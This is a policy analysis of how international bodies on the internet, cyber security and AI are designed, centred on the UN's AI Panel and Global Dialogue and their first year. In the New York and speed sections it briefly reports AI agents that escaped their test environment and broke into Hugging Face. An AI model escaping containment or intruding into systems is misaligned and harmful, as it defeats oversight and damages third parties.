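
The largest effort to explain the design of international bodies dates from 2001. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, argue that states choose rules deliberately, to solve particular problems of cooperation. They describe institutions by five features:

- who belongs
- how many issues the institution covers
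- how far it centralises its tasks
- who controls decisions
- how easily the rules can adapt

They link these features to four problems: disagreement over who gains, the temptation to cheat, the number of states involved, and uncertainty. They derive 16 predictions, including that states will want more power to block decisions when they are unsure how the world will turn out.

Other scholars then tested the predictions in eight case studies, on subjects from prisoners of war to airline fares. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, report that 25 of the 37 findings strongly supported the predictions and 4 strongly contradicted them. The prediction that states want flexible rules when they are uncertain did best, with support in all five cases that tested it. The prediction that states restrict membership when cheating is a problem did worst, with support in none of the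 three cases that tested it.

That last result makes sense for cyber security. If a factory upstream pollutes a river, an agreement that leaves out the factory's country doesn't help the people downstream, and an agreement on cyber attacks that left out Russia or China would fail in the same way. Flexibility fits the record too. The eleven norms are voluntary and the cybercrime treaty allows reservations, so governments could accept both without knowing exactly what they would later need.

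The prediction that states will give up individual vetoes as a group grows, because otherwise somebody will always object, fits less well. The cyber talks grew from 15 members to 193 and kept the veto. The only case study to test this prediction, on air transport, also found that governments kept control as numbers grew. The editors attribute this to aviation's importance as a symbol and to national security, which is a plausible explanation for cyber security as well.

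The evidence is weaker than the 70 per cent figure suggests. The case authors shared the editors' approach and chose which predictions to test, and nobody tested the predictions against a rival theory. The editors also conceded that their framework needed a fuller account of power.

Their central idea still makes it harder to judge the effect of design. If states choose a consensus rule because they distrust each other, a consensus forum that achieves little may have failed because of the distrust rather than the rule. A different rule would not remove the distrust, and the distrustful states would probably refuse to join.

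### What makes treaties work

Koremenos and colleagues explain why institutions take the form they do, but not which forms work better. Research on the effects of treaties comes closer to answering that. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a 2022 review they published with colleagues, which collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and pooled the results of the 82 better-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm.

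For treaties outside trade and finance, the team compared complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement as ways of holding states to account. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, came with better results. The team had planned this comparison in their published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so they did not choose it after seeing the results.

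Two other findings bear on UN forums. Treaties from economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Effects also tended to shrink as the number of negotiating countries grew, perhaps because larger groups dilute the text to reach consensus. Poirier suggested in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work* that small groups may also do better because they are already like-minded. If so, the shared outlook produces the effect, and a small group of mutually hostile governments, such as the 2017 expert group, would not benefit from being small.

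Enforcement has a similar problem, because states tend to accept penalties only where they already expect to comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a related point about agreements that are easy to comply with. The review can therefore show that treaties with penalties did better, but not how much a penalty would add to a treaty whose members do not want one. It also covers only treaties, so its results apply at most by analogy to the eleven norms, which have no legal force, and to the IGF, which does not negotiate.

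The cybercrime treaty is the only product of these forums of the kind the review studied. It relies on oversight, which made no measurable difference in the review. Its members will meet at a conference to assess how they are carrying it out, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The treaty may do better than the average UN treaty because states can withhold its benefits from each other. Viet Nam, for example, has declared that it will accept the treaty as a basis for extradition only with states that do the same. Governments may also ignore requests for evidence from states that ignore theirs.

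### Ranking the features

The table ranks the features by the strength of the evidence that they changed what a forum produced or what governments did afterwards. It combines mandate length with review clauses because their effects are hard to tell apart.

| Feature | Strength of evidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Strongest | The votes Iran lost in 2024, and the 2017 report that a few experts could stop |
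| Tie to bodies that can act | Fairly strong | Several examples from different forums, and the findings on enforcement |
| Duty to produce a text | Moderate | The IGF compared with the enhanced-cooperation groups |
| Funding | Moderate | Three cases of weak follow-up, but no well-funded forum to compare |
| Mandate length and review clauses | Weak | Evidence that points both ways |
| Access for non-governments | Weak | A clear effect on who attends, little on results |
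| Size of membership | Weakest | Results that do not follow size in these forums |

The decision rule comes first because its effect is visible within a single meeting. If the August 2024 talks had required consensus, the same governments, working on the same text, would have had to give Iran what it wanted, find vaguer wording or go home without a treaty. Judging most other features requires comparing separate forums, which may also have differed in other ways.

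In several smaller cases, the outcome depended on whether a body with the power to act was involved. The IGF's draft on network neutrality had its effect through the Council of Europe, and the threat of sanctions backed the 2015 understanding between China and the United States. The Tunis summit had no comparable power over the root zone. These examples are less conclusive than the 2024 votes, because a body with power usually acts on a proposal it already likes.

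The Digital Solidarity Fund, the IGF's work between meetings and the cyber talks' web portal all depended on voluntary funding, and all did less or moved more slowly than their supporters wanted. This suggests that funding made a difference, but none of these forums had assured money for follow-up work, so nobody can say how much better a well-funded one would have done.

Time limits have had mixed effects. A deadline seems to have helped the last cyber working group agree, but expiring mandates also led to years of argument over what would come next. The IGF's critics used its reviews to demand changes, which came slowly.

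The rule on access affects who is in the room. In the Global Mechanism, individual governments shut out more than half of this year's applicants. The cybercrime committee had no such veto, and Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* describes a list of approved experts from companies, universities and campaign groups. Many of these participants disliked the final text, but governments adopted it anyway. The expert groups wrote the eleven norms without admitting outsiders, while an enhanced-cooperation group with 20 seats for non-governments agreed on nothing. Access can still be useful for other reasons, such as letting outside experts advise small delegations.

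### Design and great-power interest

The results of the cyber talks, including whether they produced a text at all, depended more on what the major powers would accept than on the format.

The cybercrime treaty also owed much to governments' shared interest in it. Police in nearly every country want evidence stored on foreign computers, and Walker and Oliveira think this drove the talks. Governments have no similar interest in rules on state behaviour, and a two-thirds voting rule in the Global Mechanism would not make China, Russia or the United States any keener on them.

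Voting had its clearest effect on the treaty's content. Without it, Iran and its supporters could have refused to agree to a treaty unless the human rights clause was removed. Western governments would then probably have rejected the text, and the talks might well have deadlocked.

Voting cannot make a great power apply a rule it has opposed. The United States lost the 2019 vote and has so far stayed out of the treaty. Until it joins, other governments will get less out of the treaty, because American companies hold a large share of the world's data. The same limit applies more strongly to cyber attacks, because a handful of governments carry out most of the known operations and an agreement without them would not address the main problem.

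### What so few cases cannot show

Eight features with two possible settings each can be combined in 256 ways, but there are only seven forums here, so any pattern in the table could have several explanations. Six of the ten cyber and enhanced-cooperation groups that worked by consensus agreed on a final text, as did the one committee that could vote. If voting made no difference, the committee would still have had the same 60 per cent chance of agreeing on a text as the other groups.

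The cases also influenced one another. The same governments took part in most of them, and each cyber group started from the previous group's text. The six expert groups are therefore closer to one long negotiation with six deadlines than to six separate trials.

The forums also exclude designs that governments refused to create. Nobody knows how a Global Internet Council would have worked, because the United States would not give up its role in the naming system. The UN has never tried a cyber security forum with voting, or one that could impose penalties. Research on treaties supports enforcement more than any other design feature, but enforcement does not vary among these seven forums, so comparing them cannot show whether it makes a difference.

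## How the UN's AI panel and dialogue are built, and their first year

The UN's AI Panel and Dialogue cannot penalise a government or vote on rules. The General Assembly created both in resolution 79/325, a twelve-paragraph text it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly asked a good deal of the scientists on the Panel and very little of the governments that attend the Dialogue.

### What the resolution provides

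The Panel's 40 members serve for three years. The UN General Assembly asked them to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may therefore report that developers' safety tests miss certain dangers, but not recommend that governments license developers. Members can also write briefs on single subjects, consult outside experts informally and discuss their work with the Assembly up to twice a year.

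The Secretary-General chose candidates through an open call and recommended 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve. Members must disclose conflicts of interest before their appointment and throughout their term, but nobody has to publish the disclosures.

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and is held alongside another UN event. Ministers have their own segment, the Panel presents its report, and governments discuss AI with companies, academics, engineers and civil society. The resolution lists seven topics, from safety and human rights to open-source software. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, pick the main themes and write a summary afterwards. Participants don't have to approve the summary, so no government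 can block it, but governments also aren't committed to what it says.

Both bodies exclude military AI, so autonomous weapons are off their agendas. Governments, companies and foundations may add to the UN's existing resources if they do so publicly.

### What governments took out of the drafts

Earlier versions of the resolution show what governments considered and dropped. The table compares the final text with the second and fourth revisions of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*.

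| Subject | Second revision | Fourth revision | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on AI governance | A "substantive chapter" in the review of the Global Digital Compact | Negotiations on a declaration that companies and civil society could endorse | Consultations on "common understandings" |
| Future of the two bodies | The Assembly "shall" review them | The Assembly "may" decide whether they continue | As in the fourth revision |
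| Governments' nominees to the Panel | Due consideration, along with other nominees | No mention | Due consideration |
| Panel members' conflicts of interest | Encouragement to disclose | Duty to disclose | Duty to disclose |
| Voluntary contributions | No duty to publish | Duty to publish | Duty to publish |
| Military AI | A passing description of the Compact as non-military | Outside the remit of both bodies | Outside the remit of both bodies |

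Dropping the declaration was the largest change. Governments would have adopted a declaration in their own names, and others could later have cited it against them, as the United States cited a cyber norm against Iran. Consultations on "common understandings" might still lead to such a document, but they could also end in a few paragraphs that no government feels obliged to defend. Companies also lost the chance to endorse the result, which would have given their critics a promise to hold them to.

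Governments weakened some parts of the text but strengthened others in the same negotiations, requiring the Panel's members to make disclosures and its donors to be made public.

Governments also argued over their own influence on the Panel. Oweke recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted a say in the Panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke used to negotiate for the developing countries, so this is a participant's account, but it fits the drafts. The clause on governments' nominees disappeared from the fourth revision and returned in the final text.

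### What has to happen in 2027

Paragraph 8 is the only part of the resolution that calls for governments to agree on anything about AI governance. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", drawing on earlier summaries and contributions from others. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, gives the date of that review as September 2027.

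The paragraph does not say how governments are to decide, what form the result should take or what happens if they fail. Delegates will probably seek consensus, which would let a few objectors weaken or block the result. "Common understandings" is about as vague as the "enhanced cooperation" that governments promised in Tunis, although this time two named ambassadors are responsible and have a date to work towards.

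Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" decide during the same review whether the two bodies continue. Governments did not specify what happens if it decides nothing. The Dialogue is supposed to meet "annually" and has no end date, so it could carry on, in line with the principle that such UN mandates do not lapse by themselves. But the resolution names a host event only for 2026 and 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July meeting of policy experts, some of whom understood the Dialogue to have a mandate for only one more session. The wording slightly favours continuation, but opponents could easily stall a forum with no next meeting scheduled.

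Panel members' terms run until February 2029, so the Panel could outlast the meeting to which it reports.

### The two bodies beside the older forums

The table describes the AI bodies by the same eight features as the earlier forums.

| Feature | The Panel | The Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 40 experts | All states, with other interested parties |
| Decision rule | None in the resolution; members work by "broad consensus" | None for the summary, unspecified for the "common understandings" |
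| Duty to produce a text | A report every year | A summary by the co-chairs, and "common understandings" in 2027 |
| Length of mandate | Three-year terms | Yearly, with host events only for 2026 and 2027 |
| Access for non-governments | Members can come from universities or companies | Open sessions, but governments consult one another on the "common understandings" |
| Funding | Existing UN resources and donors | Existing UN resources and donors |
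| Review clause | Possible decision in the 2027 review | Possible decision in the 2027 review |
| Tie to bodies that can act | Weak | General Assembly, which can only recommend |

The Dialogue most resembles the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), but it is shorter and gives ministers a larger role. In 2027 it also takes on the task of finding agreed wording on who should govern what. Governments never gave the IGF that kind of task, and both working groups on enhanced cooperation failed at it. The Dialogue is weakest on the two features that seem to have mattered most in earlier forums, the decision rule and a tie to a body with power.

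The older UN body most similar to the Panel is the Working Group on Internet Governance, which was the same size and also reported before a meeting of governments. The Panel could offer governments a choice of models, as that group did, as long as it does not recommend one. But the working group included government officials and disbanded after one report.

The Panel's purpose is closer to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart on biodiversity. Oweke explains that in both, governments help to set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries written for policymakers. The climate panel takes six to seven years over each cycle of reports and the biodiversity panel about three. The AI panel reports every year, and governments cannot delay its text. But governments will find it easier to ignore a report they have not approved. The AI panel also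 has to write its own rules of procedure, which governments set for the other two.

### The vote of February 2026

The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025 without asking for a vote. At the same meeting, it did ask for a vote on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and lost 114 to 1, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

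The United States did ask for a vote six months later, when the General Assembly met to appoint the Panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Another 72 members did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

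Neither body can regulate anything. *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, from UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe, states that the Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what the bodies might become, and paragraph 8 gives it some basis. The list that the United States voted against included two Americans, and only China and Germany also have two members.

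The other objections were narrower. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it believed the Russian member's links with state institutions, including a state-owned bank, could be a conflict of interest. The United Kingdom voted in favour and asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

### The Panel's first report and its critics

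The Panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. In three months its members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The Panel's co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist.

The report covers seven areas, from the economy to child safety. Its main argument is that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act by the time they have clear evidence about a risk. The Panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. It also found that developers lack reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess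 the most advanced models. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the Panel has not shown it is independent. The Panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, for contributions without which it could not have done its work, but it does not publish the amounts or conditions. It also does not publish its members' interests. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

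Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture, but it leaves readers unable to rule it out. They note that the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. The AI panel could copy either arrangement without asking governments for a new mandate.

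Another complaint is that the report does not show where members disagreed. The Panel says its job includes documenting scientific disagreement, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that members need not endorse every point. This approach prevents any single member from stopping publication, as a few members of the cyber expert groups did in 2017. But policymakers cannot tell which findings all 40 members accept and which divided them. Publishing the dissents would solve this problem without letting any member block the report.

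Tucker and colleagues also note that the Panel warns against relying on developers' own safety assessments but takes much of its evidence from developers. Frontier AI is so secretive a subject that some dependence is unavoidable, but the Panel could still mark which claims have no independent support. They object that the report emphasises catastrophic risks over the everyday harms of existing systems. This is partly a disagreement about priorities, but they are right that the Panel did not explain how it chose its own.

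UN staff had a larger role than governments may have intended. Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) to run the secretariat, and preferred to draw on all the agencies that work on AI. ODET nevertheless coordinates it, with rapporteurs from other UN bodies. The drafting assistants come from the UN's university and answer to the Panel on content. This arrangement protects the text from staff influence better than it protects the choice of subjects and the schedule.

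The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, considers the Panel redundant because the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, already cover the same subjects. The Panel overlaps more with the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. But the Panel covers more subjects than the report, and its members come from 37 countries whose governments had a vote on their appointment.

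### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue's first co-chairs were Egriselda López, who also chairs the cyber talks, and Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador. They began consultations in January 2026 and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. When the co-chairs invited people to help lead the discussions, they received 366 offers from almost 200 people and organisations, according to a letter published by the United Nations (2026). More than 30 campaign groups had already written to them in April, proposing ways to make civil society's participation meaningful (Derechos Digitales, *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co-Chairs*, 2026).

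According to IT-Online, Tammsaar hoped that Geneva would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter.

The session took place on 6 and 7 July, next to a large AI conference. Sources differ on attendance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The UN's official event page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also counts 163 countries, so at least 30 UN members sent no delegation. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend.

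The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. But Aneja and Gupta (2026) list the country's absence among the event's main weaknesses in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Both accounts can be right, because a government that sends a working-level official when others send ministers is there mostly to listen.

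López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI can help development if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build skills as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
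- Human rights, and above all the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of these four shared aims is a norm yet, and nobody could identify a government that had violated one. Investment is essential, but the co-chairs do not say who should pay.

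Even this may overstate how much governments agree. EJIL: Talk! compared delegations' statements and found no mention of human rights in those from Japan, Türkiye or the G77 and China, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay asked for governance based on human rights law. The omission doesn't show opposition, since all UN members have accepted human rights in other texts. But co-chairs who write a summary alone can record agreement that governments might refuse to endorse, and in 2027 the next co-chairs will have to ask governments for that endorsement. The co-chairs noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

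### Favourable and sceptical verdicts

Supporters of the Dialogue mainly credit it with including countries that other AI forums leave out. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) concludes that the first cycle set up a universal process and tested its format, but that the next has to go further. Its main reservation is that universal membership gives the forum its legitimacy but also makes agreement harder. Some experts at the July meeting in Geneva thought it was the first real opportunity for poorer countries to influence global AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see what it would lead to.

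Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, praise the consultations. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and the co-chairs asked participants what the Dialogue could add to existing forums instead of assuming it was needed. They are much more critical of the result, arguing that researchers and campaigners had already documented most of the harms delegates discussed and that the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosure by AI companies and red lines that governments can enforce.

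They are right about the UN's authority. Their remedy would need a different mandate, though, and governments had just removed even a declaration from this one. They also regret that delegates hardly discussed AI in war, but the resolution excludes that topic.

EJIL: Talk! suggests, more modestly, that access to AI is the subject on which governments could make commitments. The submissions support this, since governments ranked capacity first. The information society summit is a less encouraging precedent, because governments there also agreed on closing a digital divide but then gave hardly any money to the fund they had welcomed.

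### From Geneva to New York

AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN's annual gathering of leaders in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Most of the activity on AI, however, took place outside the new panel and dialogue. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of the most advanced systems. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had meanwhile been pursuing a narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents. The American position had hardened since August 2025, when the United States did not block the resolution.

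As the Assembly opened, the Panel published a brief on AI agents that break their instructions. It describes how agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel could not have published an assessment this quickly, within about two months, under a climate-style review by governments. Tanner and colleagues list further briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. The Panel's first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

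The rule against prescribing policy is already under some strain. Bengio, whom Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) identifies as the Panel's co-chair, asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and international agreements on safe design. Members are free to hold opinions, and these are moderate. But governments that already distrust the Panel will find it hard to separate his recommendations from its report, which officially contains none.

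Others also pressed for action. In September, Finlay (2026) argued in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that António Guterres, who has championed UN work on AI, is leaving office at a critical moment. His successor will propose the Panel's next members.

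On 16 October the president of the General Assembly appointed the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, Mutryce Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. The Center on International Cooperation advises them to build their consultations on the Panel's findings.

Williams and Cha have six and a half months to prepare. López and Tammsaar were appointed on 31 October 2025 (United Nations, *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Appointment of Co-Chairs*, 2025), which gave them eight months, and they did not need governments to agree on anything. But the resolution does not require the "common understandings" to be ready by May, so the new co-chairs can keep negotiating through the summer until the review of the Compact begins.

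## How far AI resembles the earlier cases

The record of the internet and cyber forums helps predict what the AI bodies will achieve only as far as AI resembles the internet and cybersecurity. AI differs in at least five ways: the technology changes faster, fewer companies build it, the United States and China negotiate over it directly, more organisations compete to govern it, and the UN's AI bodies are not allowed to discuss its military uses.

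### Speed

Russia raised information security at the UN in 1998, and the eleven cyber norms followed in 2015. At that pace, AI talks that began with the Global Digital Compact in 2024 would produce their first norms in 2041.

Delegates who meet once a year will be discussing a noticeably different technology each time. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of its report, the Panel found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. If that continues, this capacity will increase by a factor of three to eight between one yearly Dialogue and the next, and by a factor of 12 to 75 between the 2025 resolution that created the two bodies and the review of the Compact in September 2027. The trend may not hold, and a larger capacity for software tasks does not translate directly into greater danger.

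Writing norms takes less time than the 17 years suggest. The group that wrote the eleven norms needed less than a year. Governments spent most of the earlier years deciding whether they wanted rules at all, and a faster technology could shorten that stage by producing alarming incidents sooner. The attacks on Estonia came nine years after Russia's proposal, while OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within a year of the resolution, and the Security Council discussed the safety of advanced systems two months after the break-in. But the incident did not soften the American position, since Kratsios used that meeting to warn against global governance.

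The speed of change in AI makes detailed technical commitments less likely than the cyber record suggests, but it has less effect on broad rules of conduct. A commitment tied to a specific safety test or amount of computing power could be out of date before the next Dialogue. The norm against attacking another country's emergency response teams is as clear now as it was in 2015 because it concerns conduct rather than particular equipment. Speed should hinder the Panel's work least, since governments do not have to approve its briefs.

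### Concentration

Thousands of companies, universities and public bodies ran the networks that governments discussed in Tunis. Far fewer organisations can build a leading AI system, and the United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers.

With so few developers, rules for AI should be easier to agree on and check than rules for the internet, which in 2005 had too many operators to gather in one meeting. In June 2026 France hosted a summit of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, at Évian and invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders.

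But the American government does not need the UN to deal with companies on its own territory. According to Tanner and colleagues, the US standards agency has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In June Trump also ordered a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. These agreements cover most of the leading American developers, while a UN text would need the consent of governments that have no such companies.

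The United States alone controlled one internet resource, the root zone, and years of objections at the UN did not force it to give up that control. This makes the root zone a closer precedent for frontier AI than the networks are.

AI use is much less concentrated than AI development. Chinese developers have released models that anyone can download, and some experts at the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe thought these releases had done more for poorer countries than China's diplomatic commitments had. They also noted that firms in some places choose Chinese models because American ones are less accessible or affordable. Every government can decide how its schools, hospitals and police use AI, wherever the model comes from, and UN guidance could influence those decisions.

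UN agencies can attract the companies too, at least on subjects where they have little to lose. In July ITU launched a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Its stated priority is to help the 2.2 billion people still offline, which was the main concern of the Geneva summit in 2003.

Concentration therefore makes an agreement on how companies develop AI more likely overall, but less likely at the UN. It has little effect on the UN's chances of influencing how governments use AI.

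### Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on the technology's risks and benefits. The dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

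ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one refers to an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, but that China's State Council used the old term the next day. The name matters little, but the mismatch shows how quickly accounts of the same agreement can differ.

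Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) used a more modest phrase and noted that the United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control.

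The most specific result came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who told CNBC that Trump and Xi both believed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that someone approved the system months earlier. Until the two governments choose between these meanings, an observer could not identify a violation.

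A deal between the United States and China could help the UN. If the two governments settled on what counts as an AI incident, the co-chairs of the Dialogue could put that definition into the "common understandings" due in 2027 and expect neither to object. The experts at the July meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantive without American and Chinese cooperation on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses a freely downloadable model. They agreed that American engagement in any international forum would improve its chances.

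The two governments could equally keep the matter to themselves. Incidents involving advanced AI may reveal what their companies and intelligence agencies can do, so both governments have good reason not to share the details with 191 other states. The United States also voted against the Panel's membership in February. The best precedent is their 2015 understanding on commercial hacking, which the G20 endorsed within two months but which never became a UN cyber norm.

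A deal would therefore probably bypass the UN at first, but might later give the UN some agreed wording to use. This is still better for the UN than no contact between the two governments, because neither is likely to accept a UN text on a question they are still disputing elsewhere.

### Rival venues

Governments that find the Dialogue too slow have several alternatives. Most details in this table come from Tanner and colleagues. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) describes the ITU conference in Doha.

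| Venue | Who takes part | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, led by China | Governments signed the founding agreement in July, with headquarters planned for Shanghai |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as guests at Évian | Leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, and discussed sharing information on AI incidents |
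| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Ten partners joined in June, and Washington offered grants for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals |
| ITU Plenipotentiary Conference | 179 states | Governments agreed by consensus to support AI standards and to help developing countries build skills |

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders later that year. Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries build their own AI capacity, which is also what governments wanted most from the Dialogue. But some experts at the July meeting thought it was mostly for show. They noted that it had few high-level signatories, no Western members, few African members and no clear commitments.

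Pax Silica covers the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its declaration is non-binding, and the experts questioned what it could offer without a public plan. Many of its members want reassurance that they will keep access to the most advanced American models, and they grew more worried when the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. The UN cannot give them that reassurance.

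The G7 did less on AI than might be expected from its guest list. Its digital ministers met in May, and around the same time the group updated a framework for developers to report on their safety practices. The leaders' texts in June did not mention the framework.

ITU competes with the Dialogue from within the UN system. Its conference in Doha, which ended in late November, sets the agency's work programme. Delegates reached consensus on AI, whereas the ITU conference in Dubai in 2012 had split over a treaty that touched on the internet. Agreement was easier in Doha because setting an agency's work programme requires governments to do little at home. But the result puts ITU staff to work on AI standards and skills, while the Dialogue has no programme of its own.

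These venues could leave the Dialogue with little to decide. Governments can go to ITU for standards, to Washington for chips, to Shanghai for help building capacity and to the G7 for coordination among rich countries. Some of the experts also feared that the American and Chinese initiatives would together split AI governance into two camps.

There are good reasons to discount this threat. The Chinese and American initiatives had at most 53 signatories between them in July, so at least 140 UN members belonged to neither. Governments also don't treat the venues as mutually exclusive. El Salvador joined Pax Silica in late June, less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva. One expert at the July meeting thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

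Competition makes the Dialogue less likely to produce important commitments itself, and makes it more likely that another body will adopt an idea first raised there. Such adoption depends on someone taking a specific text from one body to the other, as Luca Belli did when he took an Internet Governance Forum draft on network neutrality to the Council of Europe. The co-chairs' summary of the Geneva session is too general to serve as such a text.

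### Military AI and the Geneva weapons talks

Leaving out military AI should make agreement easier. The cyber experts' talks failed in 2017 over self-defence and the law of war, which delegates to the Dialogue need not discuss. But the exclusion removes the subject on which governments have most to fear from one another, so any agreement will matter less.

Military and civilian AI are hard to separate because the same companies supply both. In June Trump signed a memorandum ordering the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. If the Dialogue agreed that developers should restrict dangerous uses of their models, American officials could object that this interfered with defence.

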